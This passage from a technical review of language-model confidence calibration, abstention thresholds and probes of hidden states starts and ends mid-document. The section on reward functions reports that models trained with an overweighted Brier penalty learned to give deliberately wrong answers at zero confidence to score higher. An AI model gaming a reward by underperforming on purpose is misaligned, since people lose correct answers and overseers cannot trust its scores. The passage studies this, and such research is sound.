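| Y or N, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Y or N, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
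| Whether the changed answer is right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first three rows concern what the model will do, which is easy to confuse with whether it is right. Gemma gave the verdict Y to 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A probe that predicted these verdicts perfectly would miss the same 68% of errors.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a reason to expect this difference. A model decides whether to refuse a question, so its hidden states must encode that decision, but they need not encode whether its answer is correct, because that depends on how the answer compares with the world. In the small models tested, hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, and slightly worse than those features on questions about obscure subjects.

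The last row of the table, which is more interesting for self-knowledge, covers 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. It changed about a third of them to the right answer, and neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict was much help in predicting which ones. The probe was weak but better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.614. It reached 0.774 with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.862 when Gemma judged whether one sentence followed from another. The probe still contributed something when Kumaran and colleagues added an estimate like P(IK) to the comparison, so it was probably detecting more than the difficulty of the question.

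Which errors a model can fix depends on the model, so a self-specific signal could well appear here. But the experiment did not test a probe on another model's hidden states, so it is unknown whether one would have done as well. When the researchers replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones, the probe predicted successful corrections with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. Gemma may often have been able to answer these questions correctly from the start, so a probe could predict many of these corrections by identifying easy questions.

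They also tested whether the hidden state at the line break affects the verdict. When they scrambled the answer's tokens, Gemma could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring only the original state at the line break recovered about three-quarters of the lost ability. Removing that state from an otherwise intact prompt made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

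*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's commitment to its answer. Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence without telling them what would follow. A second prompt then let each model either show its answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, on two multiple-choice datasets, the stated percentages predicted correctness with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option's letter.

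The percentages were much better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.20. For the letter's probability, the difference was only 0.02. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the letter's probability. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was right.

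So an engineer who has the token probabilities for a multiple-choice answer should probably use them instead of a stated percentage. For short free-form answers, the two performed about equally well in the trivia experiment. The result also complicates the search for self-knowledge. A model's readiness to stand by an answer may well be best predicted from its own hidden states, but it counts as a self-specific signal only to the extent that it carries information about correctness.

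### Estimates that don't reach the answer

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme case in which a model's answers don't reflect the information in its hidden states. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

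When the model has to choose between YES and NO, it answers YES if the logit for YES minus the logit for NO is above zero. This margin was above zero in all 1,200 trials, but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. If the margin is 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one, for example, the model answers YES to both, but a threshold between the two values would separate them.

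Villuri and colleagues fitted such a threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The threshold was about 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting it at the median margin worked equally well and didn't require marked answers, only knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%. The examples moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, but left the ranking of the trials largely unchanged. They seem to have corrected a bias towards YES more than they improved the model's logic. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding that examples improve the calibration of P(True) more than its ranking.

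A probe on the hidden states reached 0.964, so the margin had lost only a little of the information. In the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the model, the margin reached 0.98 and the probe 0.99. The output logits of these models already contained most of the information a probe could find.

The larger models had other problems expressing it. When they answered freely, the 8-billion-parameter model got 85% right and the 4-billion-parameter model got 93%. The 8-billion-parameter model scored lower largely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94%.

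When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe shows which of three things has gone wrong:

- The estimate is miscalibrated if the margin ranks the cases well but the threshold is in the wrong place. Moving the threshold fixes this, and nobody needs the hidden states.
- It is concealed if a probe ranks the cases well and the margin doesn't. Getting it out then requires access to the hidden states.
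- It is absent if both are near chance, in which case a probe of this kind has nothing to recover.

The all-YES model's failure was mainly miscalibration, though a small part was concealed information. To test whether the comparison could also detect absent information, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the model could not identify it from the position alone. The 0.6B model again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the information was close to absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so some of the information was concealed.

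None of this requires self-knowledge. Because the model always answered YES, its answer was correct exactly when the conclusion was valid, and validity is a property of the text. A probe on the hidden states of a different model, Phi-3.5, reached 0.990 on the same trials, higher than the 0.964 from the 0.6B model's own hidden states. Part of the signal didn't depend on the logic, because some of the false conclusions were implausible in themselves. Probes still reached 0.82 when the prompt left out the premises.

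Villuri and colleagues also tested the more usual setting, in which the model writes the conclusion itself. They compared probes with ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. Under strict marking by two strong language models, the text features reached 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, while the probe reached 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text. Kirin likewise lists long solutions and low token probabilities as simple signs of error.

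The researchers' keyword-based marking could also mislead, because it depended partly on surface features of the text. A probe could appear to predict correctness by detecting those features, even on new logical structures. These models rarely wrote a valid conclusion, so surface features may reveal less about correctness in a model that writes well and makes subtler mistakes.

### Training a model to report its confidence honestly

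One remedy for unreliable confidence is to fine-tune the model on answers marked correct or incorrect, so that it learns to predict the mark. P(IK) was an early version of this. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, makes the general case for such training.

A newer approach builds confidence into the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. In the standard version, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guessing costs nothing, and a guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q as well, and subtracted a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and the result:

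reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting the true probability. If p is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while reporting 100% gives 0.40 and reporting 50% gives 0.45. Reporting the true probability gives an average reward of p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

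Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B in this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They compared the result with a model given standard training, and with a linear probe and a separate fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter classifier, both trained on the standard model's marked answers. The last two columns show averages over six datasets that the training didn't cover.

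| Source of the confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Training with the Brier term, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with the Brier term (62.1%) as without it (63.0%). The model trained with the Brier term also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. Without the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the standard model to write such an analysis only lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

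The gains were less clear in mathematics, where the separate classifier had the same calibration error as the model trained with the Brier term (0.10) and ranked answers better (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large.

Damani and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for the better transfer, that a model stating its own confidence can draw on the representations it used to solve the problem, which would be a form of self-specific signal. But the written analysis and the different training method could also explain the better transfer. The comparison can't separate these explanations because no other model learned by the same method to state confidence in these answers.

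### When the reward pays for wrong answers

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that when the two parts of the reward are poorly balanced, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose, because a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. If the Brier penalty has twice the weight of the correctness reward, a model that tries to answer correctly and reports its true probability p of being right scores 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.3 the average is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

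They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with this doubled penalty. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 21% under the standard reward to 10% on the hardest questions, and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty. For the easier problems, this is worse than the calculation suggests, because the model got them right 53% of the time under the standard reward. Perhaps the model learned to give up during early training, when its chances of being right were still below one half. On BigMath, another mathematics set, accuracy hardly changed. With the single penalty, accuracy stayed within about 3 percentage points of its level under the standard reward on all of these datasets.

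Using the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for being right, reduced accuracy to almost zero everywhere. The logarithmic score, another common measure of probability estimates, is riskier than the Brier score because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. When it is added to the standard reward at full weight, giving up becomes the better choice whenever p is below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the logarithmic score a much smaller weight.

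Some of the rewards that never favour a wrong answer punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues ordered the rewards by this difference and found that the trained models mostly erred in the expected direction. Models trained only for correctness, which were not penalised for overconfidence, were the most overconfident.

Other work from 2026 changes parts of the training besides the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state a confidence for its reasoning as well as for its answer, and uses both in training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a round of supervised training on calibrated confidence before reinforcement learning. Averaged over five reward methods, the added round improved the Brier score, calibration error and AUROC, and raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem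 and 1.5 on unfamiliar ones. On its own, the supervised round improved calibration but lowered AUROC on unfamiliar problems from 0.657 to 0.612.

Calibration training still transfers poorly to new subjects. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with the reward from Damani and colleagues. The model's confidence became well calibrated on problems from another mathematics competition but remained much less so on factual questions. Further training on the new questions, without any marked answers, improved its calibration considerably.

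## From a confidence score to calibrated probabilities and abstention

An engineer can often fix a badly calibrated confidence score without retraining the model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives each answer one of three confidence scores, and someone then marks each answer right or wrong.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 430 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
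| 0.80 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 70 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) weights the gap in each group i by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and N is the total number of answers. The example gives 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.135.

Real scores usually take many values, so the expected calibration error (ECE) depends partly on how researchers divide them into bins. If half the scores in a bin are 0.1 too high and the other half are 0.1 too low, the errors cancel and the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

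Coverage and selective risk both depend on the abstention threshold t:

coverage(t) = answers scoring at least t / all questions

selective risk(t) = wrong answers scoring at least t / answers scoring at least t

Lowering t from 1 to 0 traces the risk–coverage curve. In the example, the risk is 14% at 50% coverage, 21% at 80% and 30% at 100%. A score unrelated to correctness would give a risk of about 30% at every coverage level. Like AUROC, which is 0.74 here, the curve depends only on how the score ranks the answers.

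### Recalibration

Recalibration uses marked answers to turn each score into a better estimate of the chance of being right. In the example, the engineer can replace 0.95 with 0.86, 0.80 with 0.67 and 0.60 with 0.35. When nearly every answer has a different score, there are too few answers at each score to do this, so the engineer fits a curve instead.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

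p = σ(αz + β)

Here z is the raw score, usually a logit, and σ is the same function as in the correctness probe. An α below 1 pulls overconfident scores back towards the middle, and β moves all of them up or down. A few hundred marked answers are often enough to fit α and β, but the method can't correct errors that scaling and shifting the scores won't fix.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises. The engineer sorts the answers from the lowest score to the highest and gives each a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wherever the values fall from one answer to the next, the method replaces them with their average, and it continues until the values never fall. For example, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. This can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more data. In this example, it assigns the top two scores a probability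 of 1 based on only five answers.

As long as α is positive, neither method ranks a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. Platt scaling therefore leaves AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used 500 marked trivia answers to fit Platt scaling to P(True) scores from Qwen3-14B. On new trivia questions, the Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, while AUROC stayed at 0.779. Fitting the curve on a further 8,000 marked answers made almost no difference, because the method still only remapped the same score.

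### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average. That is positive only when p is above 3/4. If a wrong answer costs c points, the condition is

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

This is a version of the reject rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input.

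With the raw scores in the example, the rule accepts the answers at 0.95 and 0.80. Of these 800 answers, 630 are right and 170 are wrong, for a total of 630 − 510 = 120 points. After recalibration, only the top group is above 3/4, so the system gives 500 answers. Of these, 430 are right and 70 are wrong, for a total of 430 − 210 = 220 points. Answering every question would lose 200 points.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Total, raw scores | Total, recalibrated scores |
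|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 400 | 460 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 120 | 220 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −200 | 0 |

Recalibration hasn't separated any right answers from wrong ones, and the top group still contains 70 errors. With an error penalty of 3, the engineer could have earned the same 220 points by keeping the raw scores and raising the threshold to 0.9, but would have to search for a new threshold whenever the penalty changed. With calibrated probabilities, the formula gives the threshold directly.

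When the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, the recalibrated system abstains on every question, because no group of answers is correct more than 90% of the time. To gain from answering at that penalty, the system would need a score that ranks correct answers above wrong ones more reliably.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The top group had an error rate of 14% in this sample, but the rate on future questions could be higher by chance. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a way to allow for this. The engineer chooses a maximum error rate among the answers given, such as 20%, and an acceptable probability δ of missing that target, such as 5%. The method then has three steps:

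1. Choose K candidate thresholds before looking at the marked answers.
2. For each threshold, count the answers n that pass it and the errors k among them, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
3. Use the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping the upper bound within the target.

One such bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

k/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n), where γ = δ/K

Dividing δ by K is necessary because each additional threshold is another chance for one with a high true error rate to show few errors by luck. The other bound, called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the highest true error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least γ. It is harder to compute but usually tighter.

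With three candidate thresholds, the Hoeffding bound for the top group is 14% + 6.4% = 20.4%, just above the target. The Clopper–Pearson bound is a little under 18%, so the engineer can use the threshold that accepts only the top group. Adding the second group would raise the observed error rate to 21%, which is too high even before allowing for chance. If the target were 10%, no threshold would qualify, and the method would flag the target as unattainable with this model and score.

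Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven models, using a score called semantic entropy. To compute it, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. Qwen2.5-7B got 12.5% of trivia questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 10%, it answered 83% of the questions using the Clopper–Pearson version, with an average error rate of 9.1%, and 74% using the Hoeffding version, with an average error rate of 7.7%. With a target of 5%, it answered only 39% using the Clopper–Pearson version, which found no usable threshold in 4 of 100 random splits of the data. The Hoeffding version found no usable threshold in any of the splits.

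The theorem doesn't quite cover these experiments. It requires a fixed list of thresholds and divides δ among them, but Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the calibration data and used the full δ each time. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and normally stops at the first failure, but their procedure continues and takes the largest threshold that passes. An average error rate below the target also doesn't show how many of the 100 splits exceeded the target.

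### When the questions change

The guarantee assumes that the calibration answers and future answers are exchangeable, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. The model and its settings must also stay the same. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over all the answers given, so the error rate on one topic can be much higher.

Suppose the 500 answers in the top group consist of 400 about famous footballers, with 360 right, and 100 about obscure ones like Emil Varga, with 70 right. Together they give the 430 right answers in the table. If the system moves to a website for football historians, 500 answers with the same score might instead include 100 about famous players, with 90 right, and 400 about obscure ones, with 280 right. The error rate would rise from 14% to 26%, above the 20% that the engineer had certified, and the total would fall from 220 points to −20.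 The system would do better by not answering, although neither the model nor its scores had changed.

Terven and colleagues found a larger failure of this kind. They calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and then used it unchanged on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The system answered only when the estimated probability that it was correct was above 0.65, so fewer than 35% of its answers should have been wrong. The actual error rate was 23% on TriviaQA but 63% on NQ-Open. P(True) also separated correct from incorrect answers less well on NQ-Open, with AUROC falling from 0.779 to 0.648, so recalibrating on NQ-Open questions would have solved only part of the problem.

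### Questions that have no answer

A model can have different reasons to decline a question. It may have failed to recall the answer, such as Emil Varga's home town, or the question may have no right answer, such as "In which year did Emil Varga win the World Cup?" if he never won one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether one confidence score can detect both problems.

He gave five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. For each model, he trained simple classifiers on two kinds of input: output confidence, based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

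| Input | AUROC, is the answer right? | AUROC, does the question have an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Output confidence predicted answerability poorly in every model, scoring 0.56 to 0.67 in four of them and 0.54 in the largest. Models were about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones they got wrong. The answerability score from the hidden states had the opposite weakness, in that it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

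The scores of 0.97 to 0.99 overstate what the hidden states add. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and a classifier that only counted the words in each question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore also used CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. There the word-count classifier fell to 0.59 and the hidden-state classifiers to between 0.69 and 0.73. Output confidence was at or near chance (0.50 to 0.58), and asking the models directly, for example whether the question's premise was sound, reached 0.67 at best. The hidden states still had an advantage, but a much smaller one. Because a false assumption is part of the question, another model's hidden states may well carry the same signal.

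Llama 3.1 8B objected to none of 120 questions with a false premise until it was told to check for false assumptions. With that instruction, it objected to 74% of them, but also to 57% of 120 sound questions. Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspicious. The model objected to 42% of the questions with a false premise and 14% of the sound ones. If Wagner had given the instruction for a random 35%, those figures would have been about 26% and 20%.

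A system can also set separate thresholds for answerability and confidence, and answer only when both scores are high enough. Wagner limited the system to answering at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable ones that the model would get wrong. With Llama, the two thresholds met both limits and let through 75% of the right answers, while a single confidence threshold let through 31%. A learned combination of the two scores let through 81%, but could not control the two kinds of error separately. These percentages come from only 16 right answers, and when Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits, Llama met both limits in 68.

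### Training a model to abstain

An engineer can train the model to say "I don't know", or leave the model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared both approaches with Qwen3-14B. At a threshold τ, they gave a right answer 1 − τ points, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, which is the earlier rule on a different scale. When τ is 0.75, a right answer earns 0.25 points and a wrong one loses 0.75.

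For the first approach, they ran four variants of reinforcement learning three times each, using this score or a fixed-cost version of it as the reward. For the second, they collected 8,000 answers from the original model, marked them, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict the mark from the text of the question and answer. They then recalibrated the copy's scores. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, except for selective risk, which pools all the answers given.

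| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Selective risk, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

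On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter and made fewer errors, because it ranked the answers better (AUROC 0.852 versus 0.779). The difference was clearest at the stricter threshold of 0.85, which recalibrated P(True) exceeded on only 2 of the 2,000 questions. At that threshold, the selector answered 21% of all the questions, with an error rate of 11%.

The reinforcement-learning variants did far better than the original model with a prompt, but the differences between the variants were inconsistent from run to run. One difficulty is that the model writes several responses to each question, and the training compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. If they all attempt an answer, every reward includes the same −τ, which cancels out in the comparison. The model therefore gets a direct signal about the penalty for answering only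 when some of the responses abstain.

On NQ-Open, every method scored below a system that never answers, partly because an answer counted as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer. A partial review found that 40 of 62 answers marked wrong were right. The reviewed sample was not representative, so that proportion doesn't apply to the whole test, but correcting just those marks raised the selector's score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004. Its advantage over P(True) on TriviaQA hardly changed.

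### How grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes many models' tendency to guess rather than abstain to the way developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so c = 0 and the threshold c/(1 + c) is also 0. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Nine of the ten widely used tests examined in the paper marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by such scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

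Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question itself. The model would be asked to answer only if it is more than t confident, and the penalty for a mistake would be t/(1 − t), which follows from the reject rule. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints this as 2). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent rule that is easier to explain. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t.

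The later paper illustrates the problem with ordinary accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. The researchers also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

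Mathematically, right-or-wrong grading never favours abstaining. How much of today's guessing this explains is harder to measure, but smaller experiments suggest that using such grading as a training reward can have a large effect. In earlier runs, Terven and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen3-14B with a right-or-wrong reward and others with a reward that penalised mistakes. The second group did better on a score that penalises errors, by 0.167 on TriviaQA and 0.309 on NQ-Open, although its NQ-Open score was still slightly below zero.

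Stating the threshold doesn't help much if the model can't estimate its own chance of being right. In the main experiment, the original Qwen3-14B was given the threshold and still got 43% of its trivia answers wrong. The error rate should have been below 35% at a threshold of 0.65 and below 15% at 0.85.

### How well current models abstain

The most up-to-date public comparison is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The company subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the scoring rule with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, at 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong, and the other 9% or so are abstentions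 and partial answers.

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Selective risk is the same number of errors divided by the number of questions the model answered, which is about 13%. A reader who mistook the hallucination rate for selective risk would think more than half of the model's answers were wrong.

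Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, because a model that always abstains has a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%. On Artificial Analysis' previous version of the test, another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

Net scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The top score is now 67, and this rise probably understates the improvement, because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

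However, more knowledge doesn't always come with better abstention. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the net scores were level. By these figures, Fable 5.1 got about 24% of all questions wrong and Fable 5 about 22%. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, and the models abstained no more often, Fable 5.1 would have scored about −4 and Fable 5 about −1, both below the 0 for never answering. On the newer set of questions, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 under the same rule.

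Developers also publish their own figures, which can be harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that, on launch day, the company lowered the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users.

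## Own activations versus another model's activations

A probe on a model's hidden states learns partly from the question, which is also available to any other model. Researchers have separated that part from the rest either by measuring how well the question alone predicts the model's errors and subtracting the result, or by training the same kind of probe on a different model's hidden states and comparing the two probes.

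### Subtracting what the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) use subtraction in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They treat a hidden state as a mixture of question-side information, such as the topic or whether the question is multiple choice, and model-side information, such as whether the model has the fact it needs. They count only the use of model-side information as self-awareness.

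To estimate how well the question alone predicts a model's errors, the study used sBERT, a text encoder that can recognise kinds of question but stores few facts. It has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than the target model, Llama-3-8B. One classifier predicted Llama's errors from sBERT's vector for the question. Another, of the same design, predicted them from Llama's own hidden state at the start of its answer. The gap between the two AUROCs is the study's estimate of self-awareness.

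The table gives the results for ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, with AUROC in points out of 100.

| ParaRel | Llama's hidden states | sBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
| Topics held out | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |

A tiny encoder can predict Llama's errors on the original split because the errors depend heavily on the topic. In many topics, Llama gets most questions right or most of them wrong. Some of this pattern comes from how answers are marked. For example, ParaRel lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A classifier can learn that questions about people's fields are often marked wrong without learning anything about Llama's knowledge.

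For the second row, Seo and colleagues regrouped the questions so that no topic appeared in both the training and the test data. Both scores fell, but sBERT's fell further and ended close to chance. The difference between the scores doubled, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama it rose from 2.90 to 15.37. They conclude that probes use more model-side information when the question provides fewer clues.

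That conclusion is doubtful, because a lower baseline also leaves more room for improvement. On the original split, Llama's hidden states close 35% of the distance between sBERT's score and a perfect 100. With topics held out, they close 30%. The pattern also reverses on Explain, a dataset with longer answers, where the difference falls from 15.28 to 6.66 when topics are held out. (For two further datasets, Mintaka and HotpotQA, the published differences don't all match the scores they should come from.)

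### Do the parts add up?

AUROC is not additive, but the subtraction assumes that a probe with both kinds of information has an AUROC of roughly the sum of what each kind contributes. Suppose a question-side score and a model-side score each reach 0.80 on their own. If the scores are independent and normally distributed within the right answers and within the wrong ones, the best combination reaches about 0.88. Subtraction then attributes 0.08 to the model side, although its score alone is 0.30 above chance. If both scores only track how famous the subject is, the combination stays at 0.80 and subtraction attributes nothing to the model side.

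Seo and colleagues also call the difference a marginal contribution, which is more accurate. It measures what the hidden state adds to the encoder's prediction, so it underestimates self-knowledge wherever the two kinds of information overlap.

The subtraction can also overstate Llama's self-awareness, because sBERT is a weak basis for comparison. Its embedding of the question about Emil Varga presumably captures that the topic is football, but not that Varga was obscure. A larger outside model might encode his obscurity too, yet the subtraction would still count that information as Llama's self-awareness.

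The logic task from Villuri and colleagues shows how large this error can be. A general-purpose text encoder could barely tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, scoring 0.642. Subtracting that from the self-probe's 0.964 would attribute 0.32 to Qwen3-0.6B's self-awareness. But a probe on a different model, Phi-3.5, scored even higher than the self-probe, so none of that difference requires access to Qwen3-0.6B's own activations.

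Seo and colleagues also tried a simpler score that may depend less on the topic. They told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel with topics held out, this score reached 73.12, compared with 70.34 for the probe and 59.51 for the same score without the one-word instruction. Combining it with the probe gave 76.09. The probabilities come from Llama itself, but the experiment didn't test whether another model's probabilities would predict Llama's errors just as well.

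### A fairer outsider

Ashuach and colleagues replaced the tiny encoder with models about as large as the target. They write the hidden state as

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

where ⊕ means that the two parts are joined together. If only the public part, which any model could work out from the question, helps to predict correctness, an external probe on a good enough model should match the self-probe. The premium gap measures any advantage the self-probe has left:

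premium gap = AUROC of the self-probe − AUROC of the best external probe

The three main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each served as a target and as an outside observer of the other two. An 8-billion-parameter embedding model served only as an observer. In a further experiment, Qwen3-32B served as both a target and an observer, which made the comparison harder for the smaller models' self-probes.

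Of the five datasets, Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual knowledge, and MATH and GSM1K contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA questions normally come with documents, but the researchers left these out, so the models had to answer from memory. All the probes read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the target had written anything.

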